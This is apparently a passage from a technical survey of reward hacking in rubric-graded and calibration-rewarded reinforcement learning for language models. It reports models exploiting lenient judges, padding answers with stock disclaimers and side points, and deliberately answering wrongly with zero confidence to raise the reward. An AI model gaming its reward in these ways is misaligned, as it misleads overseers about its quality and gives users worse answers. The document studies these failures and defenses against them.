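| Answer | Score, bonus 0.8 | Rank | Score, bonus 3 | Rank |
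|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, hedged | 6.0 | 1 | 8.2 | 2 |
| Right, plain | 5.2 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1.8 | 0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With the small bonus, the two right answers have a 95% chance of falling within the tolerance and sharing a rank, in which case hedging earns nothing. If every answer in the group were right, all the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from that group, which is what should happen. With the large bonus, the method fails because the hedged right answer gets a rank of its own, while the plain right answer shares one with the hedged wrong answer. The paper's mathematical argument has the same limit, because it assumes that the spurious part of a score is always smaller than half the gap between adjacent quality levels.

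In the planted experiment, clustering kept hedging low and preserved accuracy even with 20% hedging pairs. By step 64, the model's answer to the riddle was a plain "I am a Casino", and it didn't change after that. Clipping, a simpler method that limits the most extreme scores, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

The researchers also trained Llama with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour, using three tests of mathematics and instruction following. Clustering improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and they count the other 14 as no worse. One of those 14 is hard to accept as a tie, because the average mathematics score with the reward model Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty fell from 51.6 to 33.4. That drop is within one standard deviation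 only because one of the three runs collapsed and raised the standard deviation to 28.3.

Some of the gains also reflect how badly training went without clustering. With the reward model ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, clustering raised the mathematics score from 20.8 to 45.1, but Llama had scored 47.2 before any training. These runs didn't measure hedging, and every run in the paper used the same base model and GRPO. Clustering added about 15% to training time.

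Clustering also doesn't distinguish empty differences from useful ones. If the glucagon caveat in the anaphylaxis answer received a small bonus, the method would remove that bonus too.

### Lenient marking

A rubric at least specifies how much each criterion counts. But the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each one, and a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three frontier judges rejected.

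| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false credit. The true share could be higher, since a criterion counted as false credit only if all three frontier judges rejected it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise of about 25 percentage points, so the more capable model didn't exploit the judge any less.

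Results on HealthBench, an outside test, were consistent with this. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge reached 31.6%. The weak judge's own scores did not reflect the decline and were still at or near their highest when training ended.

The weaker judge's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part. This leniency rewards answers that touch on many things without finishing any of them. The stronger judge made only about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

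### What a rubric leaves out

Accurate marking doesn't help if the rubric asks for the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model from the medical run with the stronger judge against the untrained model. Frontier judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges had no rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

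| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more claims, including more false ones. The overall verdict is partly due to the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, and judges without it might have rated the longer answers higher.

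The rubrics may explain why the model changed this way. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what a judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

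The model improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, which typically reward an answer for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. It met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% after. For criteria that require a specific fact, which carry about half of the total weight, the share it met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. The difference makes sense because one stock sentence can satisfy many disclaimer criteria, while supplying each specific fact requires knowledge of the subject.

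This is the best evidence so far that a rubric can teach a model to add generic caveats. The judges' safety rating fell by 0.15 as disclaimers became more common, so the extra warnings didn't make the answers look safer. However, nobody checked how many of the new disclaimers were boilerplate. Each rubric is specific to one prompt, so some of the patients presumably did need to see a doctor. Comparing the disclaimers' wording across urgent and trivial questions would help show how many were generic. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the rise in disclaimers was smaller, from 45.4% to 56.2%, and the safety rating barely changed.

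The link between the rubrics' contents and the model's habits is also only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues had one training run for each setup and didn't change the rubrics to see whether the habits changed.

### Higher coverage and worse decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the grading criteria fixed and varies how their scores are combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a standard weighted sum, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind used for the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

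Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. Under one of them, the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

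The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading. It agreed with physicians almost as much as the average physician agreed with colleagues (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1). The result is about coverage. Nine of the 34 physician criteria concern hedging, but the paper combines all 34 into one score, so it doesn't show whether the trained model hedged too much, too little or about as before.

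The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again to see what raised the reward. The table gives the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Its last two columns show two alternative rewards, explained in the next part.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
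| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward about eight times as much as deleting the key recommendation lowered it. That deletion changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did, possibly because the untrained answers had often already failed the relevant criteria and had little credit to lose.

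Several simpler explanations don't account well for the fall in appropriateness. Scores from a different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, were lower overall but showed the same drop, from 33.7 to 14.4. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the credit for formatting and duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4 and the answers were nearly as short as before training, so the penalty worked mainly by preventing the model from learning.

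Length is harder to rule out as a cause. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness at 27.1, and the paper concludes that length is not the cause. But the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the model had to answer in 3,000 characters.

One comparison suggests that the rubrics are not harmful in themselves. When Qwen3-4B was instead trained to imitate answers that had each scored highest of six on the rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage rose about as much as it did under the best rubric reward. Picking the best of six optimizes against a rubric much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does, so it is less likely to select an answer that exploits the rubric. But imitation lowered the model's score on medical exam questions from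 65.2 to 59.5 and on graduate-level science questions from 41.1 to 36.0.

### How grouping changes the sum

Side points can make up for a missing decision. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points out of 30 for the right decision and 2 for each of ten side points. An answer with the right decision and three side points gets 16/30, while an answer with no decision and nine side points gets 18/30.

Now suppose the decision and those three side points form one group, and the other seven side points form a second. An answer earns a group's full weight only if it meets everything in that group.

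| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and its three side points | 16/30 | 16/30 |
| No decision, nine side points including all seven in the second group | 18/30 | 14/30 |
| Decision alone | 10/30 | 0/30 |
| Everything | 30/30 | 30/30 |

Grouping puts the first two answers in the right order, but the short, committed answer now gets nothing because it lacks the side points grouped with the decision. The answer that includes everything still gets the most, so the incentive to write a long answer is unchanged.

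In symbols, let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Group $k$ contains the criteria in $I_k$ and has weight $v_k$, the sum of their weights, and $V$ is the total weight of all the groups. The reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{V}\sum_k v_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i.$$

If the model meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the benefit of getting better at criterion $i$ in group $k$ is

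$$\frac{v_k}{V}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j,$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the same group.

The product changes the incentive. Suppose the model makes the right decision 10% of the time and includes each of the three side points in that group 90% of the time. Under the weighted sum, expected reward rises at a rate of 2 points with the probability of including a side point and 10 points with the probability of making the right decision. With grouping, these rates are $16\times0.1\times0.9^2\approx1.3$ and $16\times0.9^3\approx11.7$. Grouping therefore shifts the incentive from side points the model already usually includes to the decision it usually gets wrong.

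Grouping can only enforce what the criteria mention, and few rubrics forbid burying the decision or ordering a needless test. The full method, ProRubric, therefore has a language model rewrite each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups. The group on recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

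That group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that failed it but met the other three would still get about 75% of the reward. The reward is still a weighted sum, but now over groups of criteria instead of single criteria.

### Why appropriateness stayed low

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and also did better on coverage. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers tried several other ways of combining the criteria:

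| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
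| ProRubric plus a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the damage. Asking the judge for one overall score did as well as ProRubric, so the all-or-nothing rule matters less than it seems to. None of the better rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Failure clauses contributed about two points, roughly the variation between repeated runs.

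The remaining gap is more likely to come from the list of criteria than from the sum across groups, which is the paper's explanation. A medical rubric in this collection has around 30 criteria, nearly all of which require something to be present, so an answer must be long to satisfy them however the points are combined. Extra material can still earn credit in the sum across groups, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single group has no such sum and its appropriateness was 36.9, the same as ProRubric's.

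The last row of the table supports this. It adds a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, which raised appropriateness by 6.3 points without reducing coverage. Adding the same criterion to the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. The comparison slightly overstates the criterion's benefit, since the criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' test. The criterion also seems to act mostly as a length penalty, and the training judge often marked reasonable answers as failing it. Still, training with a rubric that has no criterion for focus is unlikely to produce focused answers.

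The damage also depends on the subject. On a separate test that used the same four criteria for every subject, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers can't explain. In science, the judges disagreed about whether the answers had got worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in about 90% of the comparisons it decided. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges seem to have weighed those qualities differently. Some readers may want a coverage answer from a literature review, but it is a poor reply to a parent whose baby has a fever.

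### How fast a model finds a stock phrase

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment that, unlike the rubric experiments above, isolates a single habit. One judge marks the answer against its rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The four features, which did not include hedging, were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format.

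Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On medical questions, it took about 68 steps to learn to exploit a bonus for a warm closing phrase, 91 for a particular stock wording, and 460 for self-praise. It was slow to find features that good answers tended to lack early in training. The ones it found quickly were about equally common in good and bad answers, so learning the task did little to discourage them.

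A medical disclaimer is also a stock closing phrase that often appears in good answers. If the pattern holds, a model would quickly find a reward for disclaimers. This guess is based on six runs with one small model, and the bonus was larger than most accidental biases would be. A run in CHERRL with a bonus for "consult a professional" could test it directly.

### Changing the rubric at every step

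In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such habits raise the reward less reliably. At each training step, they remove a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward. Every answer in a group is scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Their experiments concern coverage and template-like answers, not hedging.

Without dropout, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. With dropout, which removed half the criteria at each step, the stronger judge's average over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2%. On scientific questions, the average was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without. The peaks hardly changed, so dropout mostly slows the later decline. It doesn't stop the decline, since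 the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Each condition had only one run.

A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most scored 27.0% on the medical test, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

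Dropout works less well when two criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If both reward a referral to a doctor, for example, and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which gave better results in both subjects and at every model size.

Randomly dropping rubric criteria still seems poorly suited to stopping generic caveats. The paper's analysis shows that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout shrinks each answer's average advantage but does not change its sign. A disclaimer that earns credit under the full rubric still earns it on average, and adding one takes only a sentence.

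## The theory of rewards that score stated confidence

Clustering, grouped criteria and rubric dropout are all meant to stop graders from rewarding empty caution, but none of them gives a model a reason to express doubt when it is uncertain. To do that, a scoring rule must reward doubt when the answer is unreliable and penalize it when the answer is sound. The mathematics of such rules starts from the simplest grader, which only checks whether an answer is right or wrong.

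### Why guessing beats abstaining

A right-or-wrong checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p > 0$.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when only correct answers earn points, there is always a guess with a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a question has a finite number of plausible answers and at least one is right, the model's probabilities for those answers add up to at least 1, so at least one probability is above zero. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random date and nothing by admitting ignorance.

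The effect shows up in real scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. Developers choose models and training methods partly by accuracy scores like these.

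### A penalty that sets a threshold

The classic remedy is to take off $L$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $L/(1+L)=t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The last column of the table gives the expected score of a model that answers when it has an 80% chance of being right.

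| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | Expected score at $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.00 |

The old American SAT used the scoring rule in the second row. It took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, so a blind guess was worth zero on average. Even a small penalty would change the SimpleQA ranking, because GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

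In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) apply the same rule in training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Their $\lambda$ is the $L$ above, so the threshold for answering is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They suggest $\lambda=1$ for homework help (a 50% threshold) and $\lambda=100$ for medical diagnosis (99%).

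A grader can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors, by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version, so the two have the same threshold. They also train a model identically under standard GRPO, because its rescaling within each group removes the difference. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the choice matters there. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty version spreads the rewards ten times as widely.

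Kalai and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the case, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. They therefore suggest stating the penalty in the question itself. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that answers more readily scores better under low penalties and one that abstains more scores better under high penalties, so neither is clearly better. If it is stated, a single model can be best under every penalty by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. They call this "behavioral calibration".

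Current models only partly follow a scoring rule when they are told what it is. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions with stated scoring to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four had negative scores, so a model that abstained every time would have beaten them. Mohamadi and colleagues found even less response in eleven models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. Those models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with stated penalties as high as 100. The two studies used very different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

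A threshold penalty also doesn't score hedges. "Adrenaline" and "I'm not sure, but adrenaline" both earn 1 point when adrenaline is right. If the threshold is 50%, a model that is 51% sure is scored the same way as one that is 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a simplification.

### Scoring a hedge between an answer and an abstention

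John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a finer scale in a 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. According to the summary on Upcarta, a site that collects recommended talks, he argued that training a model to imitate good answers would not stop it from making things up, and that reinforcement learning could help it express uncertainty. He proposed scoring a plain right answer highest, a plain wrong one lowest, and hedged answers in between. Fein and colleagues use the same order to test reward models, with an uninformative answer added in the middle.

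The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Take these invented scores:

| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | −3 |
| Hedged | 0.5 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

A plain answer scores $4p-3$ on average and a hedged one scores $1.5p-1$. The best policy is to abstain below a confidence of 67%, hedge between 67% and 80%, and answer plainly above 80%. Raising the score for a hedged right answer from 0.5 to 0.95 leaves the order of the scores unchanged but makes hedging the best choice from 51% to 98%, so a model trained on these scores would hedge nearly everything. If a hedged right answer scores 0.5 but a hedged wrong one scores $-2.9$, hedging is never the best choice.

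This is why Schulman objected to reward models that learn from rankings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores depends only on how often raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 95% of the time, the scores differ by 2.9 points, whether the mistake is trivial or lethal. If they prefer plain wording to a hedge 95% of the time when both answers are right, the hedged answer also scores 2.9 points lower. The model's best policy depends on how much better one answer is than another, which raters' agreement on the better answer doesn't measure.

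### Proper scoring rules

Instead of choosing between a plain answer and a hedged one, a model can state a probability. Write $q$ for that stated confidence and $a$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule $S(q,a)$ turns the two into a penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call a rule proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability $p$:

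$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(p,a)] \le \mathbb{E}\,[S(q,a)] \quad \text{for all } q.$$

The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the report. The other term is the squared distance between the report $q$ and the true probability $p$, so only $q=p$ minimises the expected penalty.

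Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between $q$ and $a$, and the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Under this rule, anyone who is more than 50% sure minimizes their expected penalty by stating 100%.

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to build every proper rule from a convex function, one whose slope never decreases. The function gives the score an honest forecaster expects at each value of $p$. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out the general theory in 2007, and Damani and colleagues take their definition from that paper.

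Among forecasters, "hedging" means reporting something other than one's real belief, usually to get a better score or to avoid blame. A forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain is hedging if they believe the chance is 90%, but not if they believe it is 60%. Proper scoring rules exist largely to discourage this kind of hedging. A grader that has only the wording can't distinguish such a hedge, like an empty caveat on a sure answer, from honest doubt. A proper scoring rule can penalise the hedge and not the honest doubt, because it compares the stated confidence with the outcome.

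### Correctness minus the Brier score

A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports that probability honestly, its expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p=1$ and also when $p=0$. A model that doesn't know the answer can therefore still get a score of zero by writing nonsense. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence likewise has no calibration error.

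Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for being right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer and then state a confidence. The reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. Subtracting the expected Brier score from $p$ gives the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

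Both parts of their theorem follow from this line. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$. It then equals $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%.

Here $p$ has to mean the probability that the answer is right given what the model can work out, because the answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it.

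Under this formula, RLCR always rewards a higher chance of success, but only slightly on very hard questions. Raising the chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. Under right-or-wrong marking, both improvements add 0.10. The problem is worse with an abstention reward. Damani and colleagues note that a model that has learned to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them.

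The part of the theorem about correctness compares only honest reports, and models rarely start out honest in this sense. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and claims to be certain. Its expected reward is −0.40. That would rise to 0 if it wrote nonsense and stated zero confidence, and to 0.09 if it kept its answer and stated 30% confidence. Honesty earns the most, but giving up earns nearly as much and is also a large improvement on claiming certainty. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two a training run will reach first.

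### When a deliberate mistake pays more

A developer who cares about calibration might be tempted to give the Brier score more weight. With weight $k$, an honest model expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

At $k=2$ this becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on every question where it has less than an even chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. For any $k$ above 1, the model does better by giving up whenever $p$ is below $1-1/k$, which is 75% at $k=4$.

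Such a failure could be hard to spot, because a developer who watched only the reward and the calibration would think training was going well. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Under the doubled weight, an honest model earns an average reward of 0.72 on the easy questions and −0.12 on the hard ones, or 0.30 overall. If it gives up on all the hard questions, the average reward rises to 0.36 and the mean Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.045, but accuracy falls from 60% to 45%.

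Tan and colleagues add that overall accuracy could rise while this happens, if the model improves on easy questions faster than it gets worse on hard ones. In their training runs, the doubled weight reduced accuracy most on the harder questions of one dataset.

On any one question, the best policy is either to try fully or to give up completely. A model could instead answer properly on two attempts out of three, write nonsense on the third, and lower its stated confidence to match. Mixing like this is never better than both extremes, because an honest model's expected reward is a convex function of $p$, and a convex function is always highest at one end of a range.

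Log loss, another proper scoring rule, fails even at its ordinary weight. It charges $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With one point added for correctness, an honest model expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. The trouble is that the penalty has no upper limit. As stated confidence approaches zero, the charge for a right answer grows without bound, and sooner or later it outweighs any fixed bonus for being right. A bonus of 5 points instead of 1 shrinks the range where giving up pays to below about 2%, but no finite bonus removes it.

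A developer can keep a model out of the range where the reward is unsafe by limiting how low its stated confidence can go. Tan and colleagues divide the log term by $\ln 202$, about 5.3, which makes the reward safe for every confidence above 1/203. Their models can't state a confidence below 1/202, so they never reach the unsafe range. Models also don't always exploit a reward that can be exploited. Damani and colleagues trained one model with the unmodified log reward on a question-answering dataset and saw no sign that it was giving up.

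### Conditions for a reward that cannot be exploited

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Neither function has to come from adding a bonus to a known scoring rule. They ask for three properties:

- As stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
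- Stating the true probability is always a best report.
- The expected reward of an honest model never falls as its chance of being right rises.

The reward for stating $q$ when the true probability is $p$ is $p f(q) + (1-p) g(q)$. For this to peak at $q=p$, its slope there must be zero:

$$p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0.$$

So the two slopes must have a fixed ratio. There has to be a function $m(q)$, never negative, such that

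$$f'(q) = (1-q)\,m(q), \qquad g'(q) = -q\,m(q).$$

For RLCR, $m$ is 2 at every confidence. When $m$ is above zero everywhere, the true probability is the only report that maximizes the expected reward. Right-or-wrong marking has an $m$ of zero everywhere, so the confidence the model states doesn't affect its reward.

The third property turns out to be easy to check. An honest model expects $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. Differentiating this and cancelling the terms that add up to zero leaves $f(p)-g(p)$. This gap can only grow with confidence, since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, so it is smallest at zero confidence. The whole condition therefore comes down to $f(0)\ge g(0)$: *at zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.*

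| Reward | Right answer, zero confidence | Wrong answer, zero confidence | Expected reward if honest | Giving up pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | $p$ | never |
| Correctness minus half the Brier score | 0.5 | 0 | $p(1+p)/2$ | never |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0 | 0 | $p^2$ | never |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −1 | 0 | $p(2p-1)$ | $p<0.5$ |
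| Brier score alone, as a penalty | −1 | 0 | $-p(1-p)$ | $0<p<1$ |
| Correctness minus log loss | no lower limit | 0 | $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | $p$ below about 0.65 |

RLCR only just passes, for the same reason that it gives little reward for effort on hard questions. Halving the Brier weight gives it a margin, and raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% then adds 0.065 to the expected reward instead of 0.03. However, this also halves the penalty for misreporting confidence. The theory doesn't determine the best weight, except that it can't be above 1.

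In this theory, $p$ is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is good. The checker that looks only for the word "adrenaline", for example, passes an answer that lists every drug. A model could give that list, state 100% confidence and collect the full reward of 1. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because the checker always accepts the list. A reward that meets every condition above would still favour the list over a committed answer with any chance of being wrong.

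The conditions also apply only to answers that are completely right or completely wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, so their theorem doesn't cover a medical rubric with thirty weighted criteria.

### The Brier reward as an average of thresholds

The threshold penalty and the Brier reward look like different ideas, but the Brier reward is an average of threshold penalties. Imagine grading one answer many times, with a different threshold $t$ each time. Instead of deciding separately whether to answer under each threshold, the model states one confidence $q$. The grader counts this as answering under every threshold below $q$ and abstaining under every threshold above it. If $w(t)$ is the weight on threshold $t$, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

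$$f(q)=\int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q)=-\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Now set $w(t)=2(1-t)$. The factor $1-t$ cancels in the second integral, and the results are

$$f(q)=2q-q^2=1-(1-q)^2, \qquad g(q)=-q^2.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. The weights add up to 1, so this is a true average. It also gives another way to see where $p^2$ comes from. Under a single threshold, a model that answers only when it should expects $(p-t)/(1-t)$ if $p$ is above $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weighted average of that is

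$$\int_0^p 2(1-t)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t}\,dt = p^2.$$

No threshold creates an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because abstaining carries no penalty, so an average of thresholds doesn't either. Tan and colleagues prove the converse, that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of threshold penalties, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller fixed amount for wrong ones.

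Schulman's scale fits the same pattern. The table's invented scores for plain and hedged answers are the equal-weight average of two threshold penalties, one at 67% and one at 80%. A hedge then means "sure enough for the lower threshold but not for the higher one". With more levels of wording, the scale would come closer to a stated probability. Tan and colleagues also show that when a model can state only fixed levels of confidence, one of the two levels that bracket the true probability is always a best report.

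RLCR puts three-quarters of its weight on thresholds below 50% and only 1% on thresholds above 90%. Those high thresholds carry large penalties, so they still account for 19% of the penalty for a wrong answer given with full confidence. But the whole penalty never exceeds one point. This limit seems reasonable for film trivia but too lenient for drug doses, where a reader may want the penalty for a wrong answer to be far larger than the reward for a right one.

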